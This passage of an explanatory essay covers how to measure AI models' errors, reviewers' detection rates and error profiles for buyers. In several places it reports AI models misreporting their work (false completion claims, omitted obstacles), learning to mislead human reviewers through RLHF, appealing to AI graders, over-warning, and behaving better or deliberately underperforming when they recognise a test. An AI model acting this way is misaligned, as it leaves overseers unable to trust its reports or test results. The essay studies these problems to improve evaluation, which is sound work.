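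For longer sessions, Anthropic uses an automated audit of about 3,200 investigations per model. A judge model scores the transcripts for several kinds of misleading behaviour, including false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified. Opus 5 did about as well as recent models or better on nearly all of them, and was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. It misrepresented files and tool outputs slightly more often, but the difference was within expected noise. These results are averages on a scale that goes up to 10, so many slightly incomplete summaries could produce the same average as a few entirely false ones.

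An evaluator can check many completion claims without a judge model. For example, the evaluator can run the tests if the agent reports in its summary that they all pass, or look in the outbox if the agent reports that it emailed a supplier. The share of these claims that are false is easy to understand, and a developer could publish it alongside the average score.

### What the newest cards can tell a buyer

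Other developers' results are hard to compare with these. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles, which is much the same behaviour that Anthropic's code-summary test measures. But the two companies use different tasks, so the cards don't show whose models do it more.

None of the three tests in Anthropic's July card would have detected the poor calibration about novelty that thezvi noted in the card for Mythos 5.2. In September, OpenAI cautioned in the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies to Anthropic's perfect scores.

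Gemini 4's low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience don't settle whether Google's model reports flaws in its own work. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* distinguishes between admitting ignorance of a fact and admitting mistakes after a task. A model may decline to guess the heating value of coal coke and still leave a failing test out of its summary. A buyer should check each model card for a test of how the model reports on its finished work, and treat a missing result as unknown.

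### Too many warnings

A model can avoid unflagged flaws by attaching warnings to everything. Anthropic's audits include a "wet blanket" score for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Opus 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. The score measures tone, so it would miss a polite warning about a problem that doesn't exist. Other complaints about Opus 5 are more relevant to over-warning. It sometimes confessed to faults in an over-dramatic or distracting way, apologised unprompted for earlier messages, and kept rechecking answers it had already verified.

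To see the cost of unnecessary warnings, suppose two models each summarise 1,000 coding sessions, of which 200 contain a flaw:

| | Model A warns | Model A doesn't warn | Model B warns | Model B doesn't warn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flaw present (200) | 190 | 10 | 170 | 30 |
| No flaw (800) | 400 | 400 | 40 | 760 |

Model A misses 5% of the flaws and Model B misses 15%, so a developer could truthfully claim in a release post that A is a third as likely to miss a flaw. But A also gives warnings in about half of the sessions without flaws, and only 32% of its warnings are justified, compared with 81% of B's.

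If each warning takes ten minutes to check, the user spends about 98 hours checking A's warnings and 35 checking B's. With A, she spends 63 more hours and finds 20 more flaws, or about one for every three extra hours. That would be worthwhile for software that controls a medical device, but not for a prototype. The calculation assumes that she takes every warning seriously. If she gets tired of false alarms and ignores just one in nine of A's warnings, she will find fewer flaws with A than with B.

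The evaluator should count a warning as correct only if it names the actual flaw. A sentence such as "further testing may be needed" applies to any program, so a model could add it to every summary without helping anyone.

The code-summary test covers only the top row of this table because every session in it contains a problem. A model that always warned about everything would score very well. The July test of lazy investigation is also one-sided, since it has no problems in which the machine is faulty. Developers could fix both tests by adding the missing cases and publishing the two error rates together.

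### Who designs and marks the tests

Nearly all of these results come from tests that the developer designed, ran and graded, and outsiders often can't inspect the method. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about an internal hallucination test and omits even the number of items.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the graders come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic checked for favouritism by asking models to score transcripts from a weaker model, telling them sometimes that Claude had produced the transcript and sometimes that another AI had. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias, and Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by at most 0.4 points out of 10. These results are reassuring about favouritism,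 but the check doesn't test for shared blind spots. If the model and its grader both treat guest orders as unimportant, the grader will accept a summary that doesn't mention them.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed internal signs that test awareness affected a choice.

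In Anthropic's favour, much of the damaging evidence about Opus 5 comes from the company's own card. Anthropic probably wouldn't have published the cube puzzle if it only wanted to make the model look good. But readers still depend on Anthropic to choose which failures to disclose.

Two outside evaluations fit Anthropic's account. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 before release, and Anthropic reprinted its findings word for word. In a test of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research, Opus 5's reasoning and output disagreed in 1.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. Kirgis and colleagues had Opus 4.8 work for days on two research projects and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. However, the institute was studying a different behaviour, and two projects are far too few to confirm a failure rate of 3.7%.

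An outside team could repeat the code-summary test fairly easily by collecting 200 coding sessions, half with a known flaw and half without, and asking each model to summarise them. Programmers who don't know which model wrote a summary would decide whether it names the flaw or warns about one that isn't there. With 100 flawed sessions, the team should see about 15 failures at Opus 4.7's implied rate and four at Opus 4.8's, which is enough to tell the two apart. Distinguishing Opus 4.8's 3.7% from Fable 5's 4.6% equally reliably would take nearly 8,000 flawed sessions per model. The team should also have each model do some of the jobs itself, to see whether it reports its own mistakes as readily as those it finds in others' work.

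## How to find out which errors reviewers miss

When a model's summary leaves out a flaw, the user depends on a reviewer to catch it. The undetected error rate is the error rate × (1 − detection rate), so it depends on the reviewer as well as the model.

In an invented case, the same reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from each of two models:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs with an error | 200 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
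| Errors the reviewer catches | 180 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| Errors she misses | 20 | 32 |
| Undetected error rate | 2% | 3.2% |

The newer model makes 60% fewer errors, but 60% more errors get past the reviewer. She would have to catch 75% of the newer model's errors to miss only as many as she did with the older model.

Her detection rate can fall even if she works as carefully as before. Suppose she always catches obvious errors and catches half of the subtle ones. The figures in the table would mean that the older model made 160 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and the newer model 16 and 64. If the newer model had made 50 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, her detection rate would still have fallen, from 90% to 81%, but she would have missed only 15 errors. A falling detection rate is consistent with both the weak and the strong form of the hypothesis, so an evaluator has to measure detection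 separately for each kind of error.

### Planting errors

Nobody can count missed errors directly, because nobody has noticed them. An evaluator can get round this by planting some:

1. Collect finished work that experts have checked thoroughly, such as 200 market reports.
2. Put one error into each of 100 reports, and vary how hard the errors are to see. An easy one might be a total that doesn't match its column. A harder one might be a growth rate that contradicts a chart ten pages later. The hardest might be a tax rate that changed last year, which nothing in the report contradicts.
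3. Shuffle the altered reports in with the sound ones, and don't tell the reviewers how many contain errors. People who expect an error in every report will search harder than they do at work.
4. Give the reviewers their usual time and tools, and ask them to point to each error and explain it.
5. Record hits, false alarms and time for each level of difficulty.

A reviewer scores a hit only if she identifies the planted error. If she flags something else, an expert should check it before recording a false alarm, because the original may have contained a real error that everyone overlooked. Without the sound reports, a reviewer who objected to everything might seem excellent. The test also has to be fairly large, because with 50 planted errors at one level and a detection rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

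*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this method to code. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug in each. On every run, Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error in pagination. Other bugs broke a convention that a reader couldn't infer from the code. For example, an aircraft may need maintenance when it reaches a limit on flying hours or a limit on flights, whichever comes first, but the buggy code requires maintenance only after both limits are reached. AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of these convention bugs, depending on the field and the model family.

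Five functions are too few for reliable rates, but the pattern is plausible. The maintenance code is consistent and runs without trouble, so only someone who knows the convention can see that it's wrong. According to the paper, one experiment inadvertently confirmed the value of specifications instead of testing review without them. An evaluator should therefore make sure no comment or test name reveals the convention.

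Planted errors may also differ from the ones that occur in practice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real bugs from 98 open-source repositories, traced back to the pull requests that introduced them. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks, and the reviewing model isn't told that each contains a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people discovered the other half later. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 valid. But the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, so it probably lacks some of the subtlest ones.

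### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planting errors takes preparation. A quicker method needs only two people who review the same work without seeing each other's notes. Suppose Ana finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's errors. If his chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether Ana found it, he also found about half of all the errors, so there are about 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about ten that neither found. The general formula is

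total errors ≈ (Ana's errors × Ben's errors) ÷ errors on both lists.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate will be too low if errors that are hard for Ana are also hard for Ben. Yang and colleagues' results show how large the shortfall can be, because the total number of bugs in CRBugBench is known. Out of every 1,000 bugs, human reviewers caught 500 and Claude Opus 5 caught 719 in its five highest-ranked findings. They had 398 of these bugs in common, so the formula gives a total of about 903. Together they caught 821, which implies that they both missed about 82, but they actually missed 179.

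Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. (The benchmark's design fixes the share of bugs that people caught at half, so that share doesn't measure human skill.) An evaluator should therefore treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum. Two copies of the same model are the worst choice of reviewers, because if they produce identical lists, the formula implies that they missed nothing.

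### How well people detect errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people detected a model's errors before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people are likely to approve. Ten students had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model's RLHF training and 47.9% after it, although the model's programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

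To imitate the students' checks, the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests, and the code was harder to read. Wen and colleagues found a similar change in a reading task, in which 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story.

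This experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in their ICLR Blogposts post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that scored its answers never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. When the critics fixed these faults in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and there was no longer a sign that the model was learning to persuade instead of answer correctly.

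The critique casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but the critics didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people. Whatever caused the change in the programs, the students accepted many more of the wrong ones. A reviewer's detection rate can therefore fall by 18 points while the model's accuracy hardly changes.

Help from a model doesn't necessarily raise the detection rate. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews had redirected their attention, which may explain why they didn't find more of the serious problems.

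The evidence is weaker for written answers. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues. In one answer, Gemini described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place and cited credible sources on related topics. The researchers concluded that errors had shifted from factual mistakes towards distortions of meaning that fluent writing conceals. However, they changed the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, which may have caused the shift. The evaluators also belonged to the research team, and the study gives no detection rates.

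### The case for model reviewers

A model can examine material that human reviewers tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which the AI had found a problem. If the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another scientist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check an AI's objection. This is convenient, but Claude Code may make the same mistake as the AI reviewer.

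OpenAI made an early attempt at AI-assisted review in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that critiqued code to help people find bugs. That year, Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

CRBugBench now provides better evidence. In February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, included 47.7% of the bugs in its top five findings. By July, Opus 5 included 71.9%, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. For a team that already has human reviewers, the most useful figure is the 64.2% of later-discovered bugs that Opus 5 found, since people had missed those.

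The models did worse on large changes, on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines, and on a company's private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. The frontier models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about 6,300 findings in its 1,000 reviews, and its top ten findings included the known bug in about 770 of the reviews. The other findings may include many real bugs, along with many that waste developers' time. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average. Most of the CRBugBench researchers work at Microsoft, which sells code-review tools, so it would be useful for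 an outside team to measure the false alarms.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, tested models on text containing three kinds of planted error. Suppose the original sentence is "Ana met the supplier before signing the contract". An entity error replaces Ana with Ines. A relation error changes "before" to "after". A sentence-level error adds something unsupported, such as a claim that the supplier offered a discount. GPT-4o did best, with these results in English:

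| Kind of error | Answers to questions | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entity | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| Relation | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| Sentence-level | 74.4% | 67.6% |

The order was the same for every model and in all four languages. But the models saw the original next to the altered text and only had to name the kind of error, so these figures don't measure how often they would find errors unaided. Some wrong answers may come from confusing the categories. GPT-4o had also planted the errors, which may have helped it recognise them, and all the models are now old.

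In these results, an invented name was the easiest error to identify, but a wholly invented statement was the hardest, so inventions are not always easier to catch than distortions. Fluent writing can make both fabrications and subtle errors hard to notice.

### Errors that models share

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors that the first missed, 10% get past both. The benefit of adding a model reviewer therefore depends on how similar its mistakes are to those of the model that did the work.

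*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

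Shared answers to quiz questions don't prove that models overlook the same bugs, but studies of grading also suggest that models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. The paper mentions several possible causes, including similar training and overly literal reading by every judge. The human raters disagreed on some items, so some of the apparent errors may have been matters of opinion.

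Shared errors also distort benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. If another model chose the same wrong answer as the judge, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A developer that grades a new model with an older one could therefore understate the improvement. To correct for this, an evaluator can have experts mark a sample of each model's answers and compare their marks with the judge's.

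Models can also rely too heavily on the author's account. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both described the code's intended behaviour. The code did something else, but every model approved the faulty condition. An evaluator can measure how much this text affects a reviewer by running the same review with and without it.

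A model could exploit this weakness by learning to write explanations that graders like, but there is little direct evidence that frontier models do this. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at pleasing AI graders, and one of Anthropic's tools produced a phrase about a grader while Opus 5 was auditing expenses, but neither shows how often this happens. To measure it, an evaluator could have a model grader and experts score the same work from an older and a newer model, without telling them which model produced it. If only the model grader's scores rise, the newer model has probably become better at appealing to the grader rather than at the work.

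### Choosing a second check

The value of a second check depends on how many of the first reviewer's missed errors it finds. In the invented case, the reviewer missed 32 of the newer model's 80 errors. Suppose check A catches 70% of all 80 errors but only a quarter of the 32, while check B catches 40% of the 80 but three quarters of the 32. Adding A leaves 24 errors undetected, and adding B leaves eight. The evaluator can compare checks by testing each one on the planted errors that the reviewer missed, again mixed with sound work.

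Executable checks are a good place to start because a convincing explanation can't change their results. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the wrong programs could pass a student's few tests, but each failed at least one test in the full set. The equivalent check for a spreadsheet is to recalculate the total from bank records. In CRBugBench, running code took up only 8% of the models' steps. When Opus 5 did run the code for yt-dlp, a video downloader, it found that the program could extract IDs from only two of nine livestream pages. But if one model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

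An expert with enough time is the better choice when the error breaks a convention of the field. The flaws in the research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied were obvious to people who had spent months on the same questions. But expert time is expensive. If a specialist spends an extra 30 minutes on each of 1,000 outputs and finds 20 of the 32 missed errors, she spends 25 hours for each error she finds. It is cheaper to send her only the work where an error is likely or would do serious harm. For code, Yang and colleagues recommend more careful review of changes that are large or mix several kinds of work.

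A model from another company is much cheaper than an expert, but the measured benefit is small. On CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in its top five findings. Combining three of its own reviews raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews from three different models, two from OpenAI, raised it to only 59.8%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive list raised the share to 62.7% and cost slightly less than the original review, though the longer list takes longer to read. A different model family may still help when the first model lacks particular knowledge, since results on domain conventions varied by family.

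For a long report, the evaluator can break the text into separate claims and check each against its source. The reviewer is then less likely to miss a false statement because the writing is fluent. Even so, if a report contains three false claims and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each, she has only a 51% chance of catching all three. Checking is also slow. The students who checked HalluHard claims spent ten hours on about 120 of them. A report can also leave out a fact that would change the reader's decision, even if every claim in it is true. To catch such omissions, the reviewer should list what the report needs to cover before reading it.

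## How to assemble and report an error profile

A company that knows which errors its reviewers miss also needs to know how often a model makes each kind, which an accuracy score doesn't show. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari et al., 2026), 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers matched reference answers that experts had checked. Claude's answers deviated from the references by 47.0% on average and Gemini's by 49.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. But on professional knowledge questions, Claude's answers deviated by 45.9% and Gemini's by 82.7%. Gemini did better on reasoning, deviating by 26.3% compared with Claude's 40.1%.

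These aren't error rates, because a good answer can differ from the reference. The other eight models had deviations of 78% to 81%, worse than the 50% that random ratings would produce. Still, a firm wanting help with professional questions would have learned little from the totals.

### The procedure

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to match suppliers' invoices to its purchase orders and prepare the payments. It could profile a model in six steps:

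1. Draw 200 invoices at random from the past year, including easy ones. If a rare type matters, such as invoices in a foreign currency, add more of them and reduce their weight in the totals.
2. Fix the model version, harness and effort setting, and log which model produced each answer in case a fallback model steps in.
3. Run each task five times, starting afresh each time. This gives 1,000 outputs.
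4. Have someone who knows the business check each output against payment records that staff have already verified, and label the faulty ones.
5. Have a second person label a random fifth of the outputs, including sound ones, without seeing the first person's labels.
6. Report the rate of each kind of error with an interval, next to the number of tasks.

Random sampling matters because staff who choose test cases themselves tend to pick memorable ones, which would exaggerate the share of subtle errors in the profile.

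Each faulty output needs a label for the kind of error, one for its severity, and one for whether the model's own report mentioned it. One error often causes others. If an agent invents an order number, takes a price from the invented order and pays the wrong account, the labeller can count one fabrication and set its severity by the worst consequence, the misdirected payment. Other rules are possible, but the labellers should agree on one before they start.

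As with the Remote Labor Index, where nearly all the work failed, high agreement means little if one label is rare. Suppose two labellers each call ten of 100 errors severe, and they have five of those in common. They agree on 90% of the labels, but two people who assigned the labels at random in the same proportions would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

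Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The company should define "severe" more precisely and relabel the errors before using them to compare models.

### Published ways to classify failures

The wholesaler could borrow its categories from MAST, a scheme that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). MAST sorts 14 types of failure in systems where several agents work together into three groups: faults in the system's design (for example, an agent doesn't know when to stop), breakdowns between agents (one withholds information that another needs), and poor checking (an agent finishes without verifying the result).

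MAST is useful to a developer repairing a system because each failure type suggests where to look. It is less useful to a buyer because it has no severity scale. For example, a wrong currency symbol and a misdirected payment could both count as incomplete verification.

FrontierCode comes closer to what a buyer needs. Lu and colleagues sort its criteria into six areas, including correct behaviour, regressions, scope and code quality. They also separate blockers from other criteria, which amounts to a two-level severity scale. However, a patch that deletes customer data and one that sends the second line of a warning to the wrong place may both score zero. Cognition writes that models struggle to infer what users want and to anticipate the long-term consequences of a change, but neither weakness is one of the six areas.

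Neither scheme records whether the model reported the flaw or how hard the flaw would be for a reviewer to notice. A buyer who uses either scheme has to add both labels.

### Five runs of the same task

By the pass^k formula, a model that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of succeeding in all of five independent runs. A model that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds in all five runs on 90% of the tasks. Running every task five times shows which case a model is closer to.

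In a small personal test, *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) ran each question three times and found one consistent error and one intermittent error in Claude Opus 4.8. One question resembled a famous puzzle in which a bat costs $1.00 more than a ball, but here the bat cost $1.00, which left 10 cents for the ball. Opus gave the famous puzzle's answer, 5 cents, in all three runs. On a percentage calculation, it gave the correct answer, 112.57, twice and 107.18 once.

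Repetition helps only with the second type of error. If a slip occurs in 10% of runs, independently, taking the majority answer of three runs reduces the error rate to at most 2.8%. The mistake about the bat would probably remain however many times the user repeated the run, so the user needs a different check.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run (bias) from the part that changes (variance), and studied which dominates on harder tasks. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Greater model size didn't reliably reduce that share, and in several settings larger models' failures were more random than smaller ones'.

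A buyer can't treat all errors as random. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such questions are easy, so models can make consistent errors on simple tasks even if their failures on long tasks are mostly random.

Consistency is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures under four headings: consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which includes how severe the failures are. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly despite large gains in capability. The paper came out early in 2026, so it doesn't cover Fable 5.2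 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much of a gap is chance

The precision of a profile depends mostly on the number of tasks. Aledhari and colleagues collected 29,140 ratings, but for only 62 questions. The 95% interval for Gemini's average still runs from 42.9% to 55.8%, and hiring more raters would hardly narrow it.

The number of tasks also matters for Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, 49.1% to 45.5%. Both models did the same tasks, so an evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each task. The standard error of the average gap is

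standard error = s ÷ √n,

where s is the standard deviation of those differences and n is the number of tasks. At the usual 95% level, a gap exceeds chance if it is more than 1.96 standard errors.

Version 1 had 150 tasks. If version 2.0 has the same number, the 3.6-point gap is statistically significant only if s, the standard deviation of the per-task score differences, is below about 22 points. That limit is hard to meet, because a patch that misses a blocker scores zero and an acceptable one may score 80. If the models are 80 points apart on one task in ten and level on the rest, s is about 25, and the gap could be due to chance. With 300 tasks, the limit would rise to about 32 points, and the gap in this example would be significant. Without per-task results or a published standard error, a reader should treat the two models as roughly level. The 16.9-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok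 4.7 would be significant with 150 tasks whatever the value of s.

Some benchmarks are much smaller. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 very long programming tasks, which each model attempts five times. Hindustan Times reports scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. For that gap to exceed chance, s would have to be below about 13 points. The 170 attempts provide much less information than 170 different tasks would, since five attempts to rewrite git in another language reveal little about whether a model can build a weather forecaster.

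Testers can easily publish margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% ± 6.2% for Fable 5 and 45.3% ± 6.3% for Opus 4.8 on the company's software engineering test. The margins let readers see that Fable's lead is real and that the next three models, which scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, are too close to rank.

#### When the count is zero

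Severe errors are rare, so a profile may contain none. If each run has a probability p of a severe error, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A model with no severe errors in 300 runs could therefore still have a severe error rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. For other large samples of n runs, this upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

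At that rate, a wholesaler that processes 2,000 invoices a month could have 20 severe errors a month. The limit is also too low if the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 invoices. If severe errors depend mostly on the invoice, the evidence is closer to 60 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

### Errors in the answer key

A margin of error doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, which matter more as scores rise. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, the test marks correct answers to those questions as errors.

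| Model's true error rate | Recorded error rate | Share of recorded errors due to the key |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |

A new model that halves the true error rate from 2% to 1% seems to make only a fifth fewer errors.

Vendrow and colleagues looked for wrong official answers and faulty questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several models and manually inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected the official answers and removed the faulty questions to produce "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect model should score 100%. One question mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its official answer was 2 until they corrected it.

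That question comes from SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems. Models made an average of 18.8 errors on the original sample and 4.3 on the cleaned one, so flaws in the benchmark caused 77% of the apparent errors. The share was 48% for GSM8K, another school maths test, but only 5% for a set of high-school maths questions. The true shares may be higher, because this method misses any wrong answer that every model repeats.

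The cleaning also exposed real model errors that people had dismissed as faults in the tests. Most of the models, which were current in January 2025, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The models had to decide whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee.

Difficult benchmarks have faulty answer keys too, partly because few people can check them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, after errors had affected 42% of them. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier of this version. That means it missed about five of the tier's 43 problems, so one remaining error in the key could account for a fifth of its misses.

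The wholesaler's verified payments will contain mistakes too. Whenever a model disagrees with the record, the checker should check the invoice before deciding which is wrong. She should also recheck some of the cases where they agree, because the model and the clerk may have made the same mistake.

### Whether test results carry over to use

An error profile can go out of date when the product changes. Mercor retested Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier, and the model's score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. The classifier was flagging more harmless coding requests and passing them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results on professional services tasks hardly changed.

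A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The company had already shown with an earlier model that such suspicions can affect behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in 2025 Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed internal activity that they associated with fake or suspicious content, the model voiced suspicion less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement.

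Sometimes a model recognises tests so often that the results are useless. Anthropic did not report the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which included scenarios about blackmail and murder, because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks, in its 2026 Risk Report, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and could deliberately perform badly on some of them.

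Most of this evidence concerns misconduct, and it may not apply equally to ordinary errors. A model that can't match an invoice to the right order still won't be able to when the task looks like a test, but it might run an extra check or report more readily that a match failed. Test results for unflagged flaws are therefore less likely to hold in real use than those for simple mistakes.

The wholesaler can make its test less recognisable as a test by using real invoices in its normal software. It should also keep measuring after it starts using the model, for example by having a checker label 50 randomly chosen payments a month in the same way as before. If unflagged flaws are much more common among these payments than in the original profile, the model or the work has changed, or the test results were too favourable.

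### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the wholesaler profiles two invented models, Alder and Birch. Each gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and each faulty output contains one error. A clerk's quick check includes looking up every order number.

| Kind of error | Alder | Birch | Share the quick check finds | Cost of each missed error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfinished or visibly broken | 60 | 8 | 100% | $10 |
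| Invented order number | 20 | 2 | 95% | $2,000 |
| Wrong amount in otherwise sound work | 15 | 70 | 20% | $100 |
| Instructions misunderstood | 5 | 20 | 20% | $100 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | | |

If the company makes the payments without any review, Alder's errors cost $42,600 and Birch's $13,080, because Alder invents ten times as many order numbers. With the quick check, Birch's errors cost more. The clerk misses about 17 of Alder's errors, which cost $3,600, and 72 of Birch's, which cost $7,400. She also has to redo more of Alder's outputs (83 against 28), but at $10 each, Birch is still more expensive overall.

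An expert checker would save less money with Alder than with Birch. Suppose she finds every broken output and invented order, and 90% of the other errors. Losses would be $200 with Alder, which is $3,400 less than with the quick check, and $900 with Birch, which is $6,500 less. If she costs $5,000 more than the clerk, hiring her is worthwhile for Birch but not for Alder.

Across the five runs, Alder makes errors on 82 of the 200 invoices and Birch on only 24. Alder is right in all five runs on 59% of the invoices, as it would be if its errors were independent, while Birch is right in all five on 88%. The company could therefore run Alder twice and send the clerk only the invoices on which the two results differ. This would expose most of Alder's errors, but it would work less well for Birch, which would usually make the same mistake again.

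The choice also depends on the job. If the models were preparing a spending report for managers, an invented order number might do little harm, while a wrong amount could lead to a bad decision. Alder might then be the better choice even without review.

Birch's advantage without review depends on a count of only two invented order numbers. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for Birch's rate of inventing order numbers extends to about seven in 1,000. At that rate, Birch's errors would cost about $23,500, still less than the $27,100 that Alder's would cost at the low end of its own interval. The ranking is fairly safe, but the $13,080 estimate is too uncertain to use as an exact budget.

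### What a release should disclose

A developer can't draw up this table for every customer, because the costs depend on the customer's work. But it could publish the figures that customers need to make their own. At a minimum, these are:

- the model version, harness and effort setting, and the share of answers that came from a fallback model;
- the number of tasks, how the developer chose them, and the number of runs per task;
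- the average score with an interval, and the share of tasks on which every run succeeded;
- the number of errors of each kind and severity, with an upper limit where the number is zero;
- the share of flaws that the model reported, and the share of sound outputs to which it attached a false warning;
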